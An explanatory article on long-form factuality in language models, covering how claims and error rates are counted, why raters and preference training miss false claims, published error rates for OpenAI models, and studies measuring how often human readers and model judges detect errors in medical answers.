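# Factual errors in long model answers and why evaluators miss them

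## What a long answer contains and how it is usually judged

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a question with several paragraphs containing dozens of factual statements. Usually most of these are true and a few are false, and the false ones read just like the rest. Researchers who study this problem, usually under the name "long-form factuality", want to know how often such errors occur and who can find them. The companies that build the models also have a stake, because they use people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further.

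### Claims, errors and how to count them

A *claim* is one piece of information in an answer that can be true or false by itself, such as "John Snow was a physician". Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, called this an atomic fact. They asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies, and people then divided each biography into claims. Average length ranged from 111 to 155 words across the systems, and the average number of claims ranged from 26 to 41, roughly one for every four words. A sentence is a coarse unit for judging truth, because in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences some claims had support and others did not.

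Some sentences in a long answer make no claim that can be checked. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 170 answers by eleven models to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Their annotators set aside advice, hypotheticals, the models' remarks about their own limits, and comparisons with no stated standard. For example, nobody can check whether the Japanese government spends "a large budget" on scholarships for foreign students unless the answer gives a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen. Niwa and colleagues also tied every verdict to a date, because a true claim can become false, as when a company changes its chief executive.

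A *factual error* is a claim that conflicts with reliable evidence about the world. For example, one answer in the Japanese collection stated that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, but the service is free.

An *unsupported claim* is one for which the checker found no evidence in the sources consulted, and it may still be true. Min and colleagues checked their biographies against Wikipedia alone, which did not mention a memoir by Hibo Wardere, but they found the book on Google Books. When they searched the whole web for evidence on 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found that 3 were true. Among the claims that Niwa and colleagues examined, evidence contradicted 250, while another 559 could not be settled either way, so counting both groups as errors would more than triple the error count. The correction system in *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano,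 Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two groups differently, rewriting false claims in light of the evidence against them and removing unverified ones.

*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. An answer with 36 supported claims out of 40 scores 90%. Every claim counts equally. Min and colleagues point out that a model can score well by writing little, since the measure doesn't penalize omissions.

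An evaluator's *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that he or she finds. A rater who finds two errors out of four has a detection rate of 50%. False alarms don't affect the figure, so a rater who flagged every claim would reach 100%. Papers usually call this measure "recall", which is easy to confuse with the "factual recall" that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compute for answers, a measure of whether an answer contains enough supported claims.

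### An invented answer with 40 claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what caused the Broad Street cholera outbreak in London and how it ended. The outbreak is real, but the answer in this example is hypothetical. It runs to about 300 words and contains 40 claims, of which 36 are true and four are false.

| Position | Kind of error | Claim in the answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th claim | Date | The outbreak began in August 1849. | It began in August 1854. |
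| 24th claim | Figure | About 1,200 people died. | 616 people died. |
| 31st claim | Causal statement | Deaths began to fall because the parish removed the handle of the contaminated pump. | Deaths had already been falling for days when the parish removed the handle. |
| 38th claim | Attribution | Louis Pasteur isolated the cholera bacterium in the 1880s. | Robert Koch isolated it. |

Three of the four errors are in the second half of the answer. The four are not equally serious. Niwa and colleagues had annotators record whether each claim directly answered the question, and only a quarter of the claims did. By that test, the causal error is the serious one, because the questioner asked how the outbreak ended. The wrong year, death toll and scientist are minor errors in supporting detail.

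Factual precision makes no such distinction, and it can differ from the share of claims that are true. Suppose one of the 36 true claims is that a brewery on Broad Street gave its workers an allowance of malt liquor, and the checker's encyclopedia doesn't mention this. Then only 35 of the 40 claims have support, so factual precision is 87.5% even though 90% of the claims are true.

### From one score to 40 verdicts

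The quickest way to judge the cholera answer is an *overall rating*, in which the rater reads the whole text and gives it one score. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of chatbots' answers to medical questions, used a three-point scale, with the middle point for answers that are mostly accurate but contain some errors. Other scales run from one to five, and many chat products offer only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Reading 300 words takes a minute or two and choosing a score takes seconds, provided the rater looks nothing up. The middle point of the three-point scale would suit the cholera answer well, but a rater could choose it without knowing which year is wrong.

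Developers who collect data for training mostly ask raters for a *preference* instead, a choice of the better of two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the training stage that uses these choices preference fine-tuning. Raters often record how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. As Lambert notes, the winner need not be correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the other answer, and both may contain errors.

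Choosing between two long answers takes minutes because the rater has to read both first. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators deliberately hard questions with two long answers each, and measured 419 seconds (about seven minutes) per preference.

A rater can also *mark errors where they occur*, sentence by sentence, section by section, or by highlighting the words at fault. After giving their overall rating, Cecil and Freedman's annotators decided whether each section contained a claim, marked any inaccuracy and explained it in a comment. The extra time can be small. When CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, a pair of responses took 455 seconds, 9% longer than a preference alone. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for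 Language Model Training* (2023), marking errors and choosing a preference each took workers about six minutes per question.

Those times probably understate how long it takes to find factual errors in an answer like the one about cholera. The workers in the 2023 study were given passages containing the relevant knowledge, and CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators could dislike a passage for its style. A rater who sees only the cholera answer must look for evidence or rely on memory.

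A *model judge* is a language model that an evaluator prompts to grade an answer or list its errors. The evaluator only has to write the prompt and handle the output. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers took 129 seconds to mark the errors in one text, about ten times as long as the models the researchers accessed over the internet. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Cecil and Freedman used both human annotators and GPT-5 to look for suspect sections, then brought in medical experts and fact-checkers for *adjudication*, a second review that decides whether a suspected error is real.

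*Claim-by-claim checking* is the slowest method. A person or program splits the answer into claims, and an evaluator compares each one with evidence and gives it its own verdict. Niwa and colleagues' annotators read the question and the full answer, read up to ten web pages that the researchers had gathered for the claim, chose a label, and copied out the passage that determined their choice. Each judgment took about three minutes and cost $2.50, and three annotators judged every claim. At that rate, the cholera answer would take one person two hours and cost $100, while three annotators would need six hours of work in total and cost $300.

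Cheaper versions exist. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, which buys about ten to sixteen minutes at their hourly rates of $15 to $25. Their checkers had a single source, and the biographies covered only people with a Wikipedia page. Nine in ten biographies had only one checker. Much of the difference between $4 and $300 therefore comes from how hard the checkers looked and how many of them there were.

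Price largely explains why developers rely on the quicker judgments. According to Lambert, a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000. At Niwa and colleagues' rates, with one annotator per claim, that sum would pay for checking 5,000 answers like the one about cholera.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect raters' preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and in the standard formulation the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 50% when the two numbers are equal and approaches 100% as A's number rises further above B's. The language model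 then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Raters don't need to read these new answers because the reward model predicts their preferences.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this kind of loop for ChatGPT, with reward signals from several sources. In an April 2025 update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. RLHF is no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a model judge applies one at a time. Accuracy can be one of the criteria, but developers still combine the results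 into one number for the answer.

The central problem in judging long answers is that raters approve or reject the whole answer, even though each claim in it can be true or false. Suppose a rater prefers the cholera answer to a plainer one that contains no errors. The training data record only which answer the rater preferred. Training then raises the reward model's score for similar text, so the false claim about Pasteur is rewarded along with the 36 true ones.

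Cecil and Freedman had overall ratings and section-by-section verdicts for the same answers, so they could measure how weakly the two were related. The correlation between an answer's average accuracy rating and the share of its sections with errors was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Even when every rater gave full marks to an answer with three or more sections, that answer usually had an error in at least one section. A single annotator checking section by section found only about a fifth of the sections with errors. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since they depend on adjudicators who often disagreed with one another.

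A weak correlation does not prove that raters were careless. A rater may notice that the year of the outbreak is wrong, consider the error minor compared with a clear explanation of how the disease spread, and still give the answer full marks. But the score is the same whether the rater forgave the error or missed it, and the score is the only information about the rater's judgment that the reward model receives.

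## Estimating how many errors to expect and where they sit

An evaluator who knows how often a model's claims are false can estimate how many errors an answer contains before reading it. Even a very accurate model will produce many long answers with at least one error, because each answer contains dozens of claims, any of which could be false.

### From claims to whole answers

Suppose that every claim in an answer has the same probability p of being false. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each claim is then true with probability 1 − p. All n claims are true with probability (1 − p)^n, and the answer contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 40, this is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Other values give these chances of at least one error:

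| Share of claims that are false | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The expected number of errors in an answer is n × p, where n is the number of claims and p is the chance that each claim is wrong. For 40 claims at 1%, that is 0.4. A hundred such answers would contain about 40 errors, spread across about 33 of the answers. For 95% of 40-claim answers to be free of errors, a model could get at most about one claim in 780 wrong.

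Errors may cluster. Within an answer, one false claim can lead to another, as when a wrong year for the cholera outbreak makes the dates that follow wrong too. Errors can also be concentrated in the answers to hard questions. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy for a model, and only 0.1% of its claims about them are false, while on the remaining questions the rate is 9.1%. The overall rate is still 1%, but only 13% of 40-claim answers contain an error, compared with 33% if every claim had the same 1% chance of being false. Answers to the hard questions contain between three and four errors each on average. Because clustering puts the same number of errors in fewer answers, an evaluator who finds one error has a good reason to look for more.

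### The rates that developers publish

AI companies publish some error rates in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had a grading model with web access look for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The models that wrote the answers could also browse the web. GPT-5 Thinking reasons at length before it answers, gpt-5-main is the faster version, and o3 and GPT-4o are their predecessors. The published figures in this table come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last column is a rough estimate from the formula above.

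| Model | Claims with a major or minor error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Estimate: answers with any error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

GPT-5 Thinking has almost the same error rate per claim as per answer, even though its answers contain seven or eight claims each, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate doesn't. By the formula, about 29% of its answers would contain an error of some kind. Many of those answers presumably contain only minor errors, and the share would also be lower than 29% if errors cluster in the same answers.

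These answers are short. In a 40-claim answer, GPT-5 Thinking's 4.5% error rate would mean 1.8 errors on average and an 84% chance of at least one.

OpenAI also tested its models on public sets of prompts that call for long answers, both with and without web access. The LongFact prompts ask about concepts or about particular objects, such as people and places, while the FActScore prompts ask for biographies. For these tests o3 listed the claims in each answer and then checked them online, so any errors that o3 missed would make the rates too low. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* are the charts behind these shares of false claims:

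| Model | Web access | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | Yes | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | No | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | Yes | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o3 | No | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

With web access, GPT-5 Thinking gets 1.0% of the claims in its biographies wrong, the same rate as in the worked example, so about a third of 40-claim biographies would contain an error. Without web access, the error rate is 3.7% and 78% of such biographies would contain an error. Web access made much less difference to answers about concepts, probably because the biographies include some little-known people, and a model can't reliably produce facts about them without looking them up.

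OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports that 6.1% of ChatGPT answers had at least one error with search, and 12.0% did without it. The rates for GPT-5.1 were 8.8% and 12.7%, so most of the improvement came in answers that used search.

The launch page does not specify whether minor errors count, but they probably don't. In the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the launch, OpenAI counted only major errors when calculating the share of answers with errors. Aigazine, a news site, read the card's values as 5.8% of answers for GPT-5.2 and 8.8% for GPT-5.1, which are close to the launch figures. OpenAI also reported there that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and academic essays.

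Error rates from different cards aren't comparable enough to show a trend. According to Aigazine, the August card listed GPT-5 Thinking's error rates as 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers, and the December card listed them as 1.1% and 7.3%. The claim rate fell by about three-quarters while the answer rate rose by about half, although the model was nominally the same, so the prompts, the grader or the model version must have changed.

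### When the two rates move apart

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and reported that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but that its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures come from prompts where users had flagged factual errors, so the prompts were harder than usual.

Arithmetic alone can produce such a gap. An answer becomes error-free only when its last error is removed, so removing one error out of three doesn't change the rate per answer. When errors are rare, the two rates fall by similar proportions. Cutting the rate per claim by a third, from 1% to 0.67%, lowers the share of 40-claim answers with an error from 33% to 24%, a fall of 29%. But if 10% of claims are false at first, cutting that rate by a third lowers the share only from 99% to 94%. OpenAI's two figures are about what the formula predicts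 if GPT-5.2 averaged 1.5 errors per answer on these prompts and GPT-5.4 made the same number of claims.

When a model makes more claims per answer, the extra claims offset some of the benefit of making each claim more accurate. GPT-5.5 followed in April, and OpenAI reported that its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, which presumably means that 23% fewer were wrong. Its answers contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI explains by saying that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer. Ten extra claims could account for the difference. An answer with 40 claims at a 1% error rate has a 33.1% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 claims at 0.77% has a 32.1% chance, which is the same 3% reduction that OpenAI found.

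The rate per answer can also fall faster than the rate per claim. In the August 2025 tests, GPT-5 Thinking made false claims at a rate 65% lower than o3's, but its rate of answers with a major error was 78% lower. A larger drop in major errors than in minor ones will produce this pattern, since minor errors count only in the claim rate.

OpenAI's later cards concentrate on difficult prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on prompts that users had flagged. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update to that model, adds prompts that call for many facts and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three sets of prompts, Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar reduction on the medical, legal and financial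 questions but only about 30% on the other two sets.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol on flagged prompts, especially at its lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use. Those rates are useful for comparing models but far too high as estimates for a typical answer. The 2025 rates for ordinary ChatGPT prompts are a better starting point, though they are probably too high for the newer models.

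Results for other companies' models can be harder to use in this way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did best among the Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty. A ranking like this doesn't give a value of p for the formula.

### How accuracy changes with length and position

An evaluator can't tell from an average error rate where in an answer to look. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. A program split each answer into claims and compared them with a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search for any claim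 the page did not support. A claim that neither check supported counted as an error, so some of these errors may be unsupported rather than false.

Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and about 90.5% at 500. It fell less in the descriptions of other subjects, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

A drop of four percentage points comes with a large increase in the number of errors, because longer answers also contain more claims. Min and colleagues found one claim for every four words. At that rate, a 100-word biography has about 25 claims and 1.4 errors, and a 500-word biography has about 125 claims and 12 errors, which is more than eight times as many errors in five times as much text. If the longer biography is roughly the shorter one with details added, about 10% of the claims added between 100 and 200 words are false, nearly double the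 rate in the first 100 words. The rate barely rises after that, to about 11% of the claims added between 200 and 500 words.

The results by position are consistent with this. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence of a biography, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across everything after the first. Most of the decline therefore happens between the first and second sentences, and a claim after the first sentence is about three times as likely to be false as a claim in it.

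Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One is *error propagation*, in which an early mistake leads the model into later ones. They measured how strongly an error in one claim correlated with an error up to eight claims later. Only the correlation between neighbouring claims was clearly above zero, at about 0.1. If 9% of claims are false overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that the claim after a false one is false about 18% of the time, compared with 8% after a true one. The claims next to a known error are therefore worth checking.

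Clustering this weak makes little difference over a whole answer, though. In the example with 40 claims and a 1% error rate, it would lower the chance of at least one error from 33% to about 30%. The method compares each claim with the average for its own answer, so it cannot detect the other kind of clustering, in which most of the errors occur in answers to hard questions.

They also planted errors by changing details in the first sentence of each biography and having GPT-4o continue from there. In one example, Harrison Ford's birth date of July 13, 1942 became July 14, 1943. Precision in the opening sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the second sentence it fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and across everything after the opening it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that small mistakes don't spread, but weaker evidence about large ones. Later sentences rarely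 depend on a birth date, and a false statement about someone's profession might lead to more errors.

Another possible explanation is *long context*. The model might become less accurate as it writes more text. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life or personal life, then write a 200-word section on the person's career. They varied the length of the opening section and checked only the career section. Its precision was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the opening section covered personal life, precision in the career section rose slightly with length, from 92.5% to 92.8%. Coming later in the answer therefore did not by itself make a section less accurate when the model was starting on a new topic.

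The remaining explanation was what Zhao and colleagues call *facts exhaustion*, in which a model states its most reliable facts first and has to use less reliable ones when asked for more text. They compared 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, with 400 words split evenly between two topics. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics with the same number of words. Precision was always higher when the model could change topic. For early life and career, it was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.4% with two and 82.5% with one.

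In one of their examples, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly gave February 2010 as the start of his term as Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh. The 200-word version had more room to describe his career, and it dated the appointment to 2009.

Facts exhaustion is the best supported of the three explanations, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect what GPT-4o knew and inferred it from what the model wrote. Changing topic improved accuracy by two to three percentage points, which is roughly comparable to the four-point decline they set out to explain. If they are right, errors become more likely the longer a model stays on one topic, regardless of how far into the answer it is. In an answer with several sections, the last details in each section would then be the most likely to be wrong, though the study did not test this by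 measuring accuracy within sections.

The opening is still the most accurate part of a biography, and the part a hurried reader is most likely to read. Suppose a biography makes 40 claims, four of them in the first sentence. At the rates Zhao and colleagues measured, and assuming independent errors, a reader who checks those four claims will find them all true 89% of the time, yet the other 36 will contain at least one error 97% of the time. An error-free opening is therefore almost no evidence that the rest is accurate, and a reader who can check only four claims would do better to pick them from further down.

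Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4o did, so the 97% would be lower today. It is less certain whether their errors follow the same pattern. Earlier research mostly supports the pattern. Min and colleagues, for example, found that later claims contain more errors, but Zhao and colleagues cite one 2024 study, by Zhou and colleagues, that found no increase in errors in longer descriptions. The effect of length also applies within a model and not between models, since GPT-5.5 writes more claims than GPT-5.4 but gets a smaller share of them wrong.

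### Rare subjects and research reports

A model should run out of facts it knows sooner when it knows little about its subject, and Min and colleagues did find lower precision in biographies of rarer people. Tests with short questions show how thin a model's knowledge can be. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers, according to OpenAI, although only 3.7% of its claims in biographies were false under the same condition. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, but another likely reason for the gap is that a model can choose which facts to include in a biography, whereas it needs one particular fact to answer a SimpleQA question.

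A model can greatly lower its error rate by leaving out claims it is unsure of. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini gave no specific answer to 1% and got 75% wrong, even though the two models answered nearly the same share correctly (22% and 24%). In a long answer, a model can likewise skip a date or a name it isn't sure of. This is harder when a user asks for 500 words on an obscure person, because the model still has to reach that length.

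Research reports also contain citations, which have to match real publications. In a news report that Human Progress republished, a researcher named Asai says that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong in a test of literature reviews, half GPT-4o's rate. At GPT-5's rate, a review with 20 citations would contain about eight faulty ones. OpenAI's rate for academic essays is much lower, at under 1% of claims, but GPT-5.2 could browse in that test, and citations are only a small part of an essay's claims. An evaluator checking a research report should find out whether the model had web access and count citations separately from other claims.

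## Reading an answer unaided: how many errors are found

People who read a long answer and flag whatever looks wrong usually miss most of its errors. Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers measures this in the most detail. No list of the errors existed beforehand, so Cecil and Freedman asked readers and a model judge to propose possible errors, then paid other people to decide which were real.

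### The 541 medical answers

The answers respond to questions a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infectious diseases. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, wrote 401 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 from a prompt designed to make it insert a factual error. Each line break started a new section, so answers had about eight sections on average, many of them just headings. Most of the results concern the 1,741 sections that at least two people read and in which every reader saw a claim.

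Twenty people made the first pass: eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. Each gave an overall rating before checking the sections. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one trustworthy source on the question and typically used one to three. This made them better equipped than a reader relying on memory, but they didn't have to look up every claim. The medical professionals could rely entirely on what they already knew.

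The readers seldom flagged the same sections. All of them flagged an error in only 6 of the 1,741 sections. Some but not all flagged one in another 402, and none did in the remaining 1,333.

To look for errors the readers had missed, Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 judge one section at a time, with the question and the rest of the answer as context. They told the model in the prompt that errors were fairly rare and that it should report one only if it was very confident. GPT-5 still flagged 389 sections where no reader had seen an error.

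Those 389 sections and the 402 disputed ones made up 95% of the 834 sections that went to adjudication. Another 35 should have contained one of the planted errors, but neither the readers nor GPT-5 flagged them. In the remaining eight, the readers flagged an error and GPT-5 did not.

Two groups reviewed all 834 sections. Twenty-one general practitioners, paid $130 an hour, judged each section from their own knowledge. They then read the comments that the readers or GPT-5 had left, and could change their verdict if they had first found no error or been unsure. The other group, 156 fact-checkers paid $30 an hour, read the same comments, searched for trustworthy sources and judged each section against what they found. Most sections had one adjudicator from each group. The doctors confirmed an error in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

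### What the readers and the model judges found

A single reader found about a fifth of the sections that adjudicators confirmed as wrong. GPT-5 found between 71% and 80%.

| Who looked for errors | Detection rate, by the doctors' verdicts | Detection rate, by the fact-checkers' verdicts | Share of flags that doctors confirmed | Share of flags that fact-checkers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
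| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5, typical new run | 67% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, typical run | 59% | 65% | 83% | 81% |

The original GPT-5 run had an advantage because its flags determined many of the sections adjudicators saw. If a different judge flagged a real error that nobody had adjudicated, the flag counted as a false alarm. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 nine more times, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without sending the new flags to adjudication. Detection rates fell but remained about three times as high as a single reader's.

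When a reader flagged a section, the flag was usually right. Readers flagged about 8% of the sections they read, which, combined with the rates in the table, implies that roughly 30% of the sections were faulty. A section that one reader passed without comment still had about a 26% chance of being faulty, compared with about 10% for a section that GPT-5 passed. The 30% figure is not a good estimate for current models, because a quarter of the answers came from a prompt that asked for an error and small models wrote the rest.

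GPT-5 could not replace the readers, because it missed errors that they caught. But an evaluator who relied only on the readers would have rated it very poorly. Measured only against the sections on which all readers agreed, GPT-5 found five of the six errors, but only 2% of its flags counted as correct. Most of the apparent false alarms were sections that readers had passed, and when adjudicators checked such sections, they usually found them to be wrong.

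By either group's verdicts, the medical professionals found only 11–12% of the faulty sections, compared with 22–23% for the students and 35–37% for the AI researchers. One likely reason is that the medical professionals didn't have to consult a source. But the three groups read different sections, which weren't assigned at random, so the ranking could partly reflect which sections each group read.

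The readers' overall ratings were also a poor guide to how much of an answer was wrong. Their correlation with the share of faulty sections was −0.39, so they account for only about 15% of the variation in that share. This correlation uses the average of several readers' ratings, and one reader's rating would probably correlate more weakly. Several of the longer answers had a perfect average rating even though more than half of their sections were faulty. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was wrong, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate".

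### How serious the missed errors were

Some of these errors were serious. Every section in the adjudication pool had gone unflagged by at least one reader or the model judge, and in 35% of their initial verdicts the doctors found a major error, meaning one that would hinder what the patient did or understood. They found a minor error in another 30%, said they would need to do research first in 12%, and saw no error in the rest. After reading the comments, they reported a major error in about 44% of verdicts.

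In one case, an answer listed ulcerative colitis among the causes of greasy stools. GPT-5 flagged this in a comment, on the grounds that the disease is limited to the colon and typically doesn't cause them. The doctor had seen nothing wrong with the section, but agreed after reading the comment and called the error major.

Cecil and Freedman then tried the same method on MedExpert, an existing dataset in which annotators had marked errors in chatbots' answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Among the sections they reviewed, GPT-5 had flagged 65 in which the original annotators had marked no error. Doctors confirmed errors in 51 of them, or 78%. Some were minor, such as a statement that patients usually put their feet in stirrups for amniocentesis, a test in which a needle draws fluid from the womb. Others could cause harm. One answer called mild bleeding after the procedure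 normal, but GPT-5 and the doctor both considered it a warning sign.

The 78% is the share of GPT-5's extra flags that doctors confirmed, not the share of errors that MedExpert's annotators missed, which nobody measured. Those annotators were concentrating on clinical harm, so they may have noticed some of the minor errors and left them unmarked. Doctors also checked 59 other sections where the annotators had marked an error that GPT-5 did not report, and confirmed only 32 of these.

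### Why the 20% is approximate

The detection rates depend on the adjudicators' verdicts, and adjudicators often disagreed. Two doctors reviewed the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 81% of them. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time, because doctors confirmed errors so often. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, against about 62% expected by chance.

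Some of these disputes are hard to settle. One answer stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker searched the websites of major clinics, found no mention of this and judged it a fabrication. But a doctor recognised it as a possible complication, so the claim may well be true.

Adjudicators can agree that a section contains a major error but disagree about what the error is. Another answer put the calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis at 200–300% of the usual amount, and both adjudicators marked the section as containing a major error. The fact-checker had found a hospital guide recommending 30–50% more calories for many teenagers with the disease. The doctor thought that many children do need two or three times the usual calories, but objected to other parts of the section.

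The comments may have swayed the doctors. About a fifth of their verdicts became "error" only after they had read what a reader or GPT-5 had written. If a wrong comment persuaded a doctor, the study would count an error that didn't exist, and the readers who had correctly passed the section would seem to have missed it.

The definition of an error also widened between the two stages. Under the readers' guidelines, they did not have to verify references, and missing information did not count as an error in a section. The doctors' instructions listed nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error, and many of the comments the doctors read were about omissions. Of the sections that doctors confirmed as wrong, 21% had comments about citations and 22% had comments about missing information. If all these sections were excluded, and readers had flagged none of them, a single reader's detection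 rate would rise from 21% to about 37%. The real correction would be smaller, because readers did flag some faulty citations and many of these sections had other errors.

Another limitation makes the readers look better than they were. Adjudicators saw almost none of the sections that both the readers and GPT-5 had passed, so any errors in the sections they didn't see count as correct text.

These problems make "about a fifth" a rough figure, but they would have to be very large to overturn the main finding. A single reader's rate would reach 50% only if nearly 60% of the confirmed errors were not really errors, and all of these were among the ones the reader missed.

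### One reader, then three, on the cholera answer

The invented answer about the Broad Street outbreak contains 40 claims, four of them false. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of spotting each error, and that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The reader misses all four with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%. The chance of finding exactly one is also about 41%, and the chance of finding all four is 0.2^4, or one in 625.

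A reader who objects to one claim in a section gets credit for the whole section, even if they miss another error in it. The rate for individual claims could therefore be lower than the rate for sections.

More readers find more errors, provided that someone collects everything they flag. If k readers work independently and each has a 20% chance of spotting a given error, the probability that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.8^k. For three readers, this is 49%.

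| Independent readers | Chance that someone spots a given error | Errors found on average, out of 4 | Chance that they find none | Chance that they find all 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 7% | 6% |
| 5 | 67% | 2.7 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 3.6 | under 0.1% | 63% |

Six or seven such readers would together match GPT-5's detection rate, and fourteen would have a 95% chance of catching each error. Each additional reader also raises some false alarms, which someone has to check.

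Real readers don't miss errors independently, because some errors are harder to notice than others and readers tend to know the same things. Many people remember that Koch isolated the cholera bacterium. Far fewer know that deaths were already falling when the parish removed the pump handle, because in the popular version the removal ended the outbreak. Three readers who all learned that version will all miss the most serious error in the answer. If they look it up, they may all open the same web page.

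Suppose each reader has a 65% chance of noticing the error about Pasteur but only a 5% chance of noticing each of the other three. The average is still 20%, and one reader still finds 0.8 errors on average. But three readers together now find 1.4 instead of 2.0, and ten find 2.2 instead of 3.6, because the error each extra reader is most likely to notice is the one about Pasteur, which another reader has often already found.

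That example is more extreme than Cecil and Freedman's data. When one of their readers flagged a section, another reader of the same section flagged it about 21% of the time. Given the detection rates and false alarms, that figure would have been 16–18% if readers had found errors independently. Their readers therefore overlapped only slightly more than independent readers would, and three readers like them might find nearly two errors out of four. However, the comparison leaves out any errors that nobody flagged, which extra readers are least likely to catch.

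### What subject experts mark

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) collected expert markings in HaluQuestQA, a dataset of 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question came with the forum's most popular answer and one from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, both averaging about 100 words. People with degrees in seven fields, from physics to law, highlighted problems in the questions and answers, explained them and chose the better answer.

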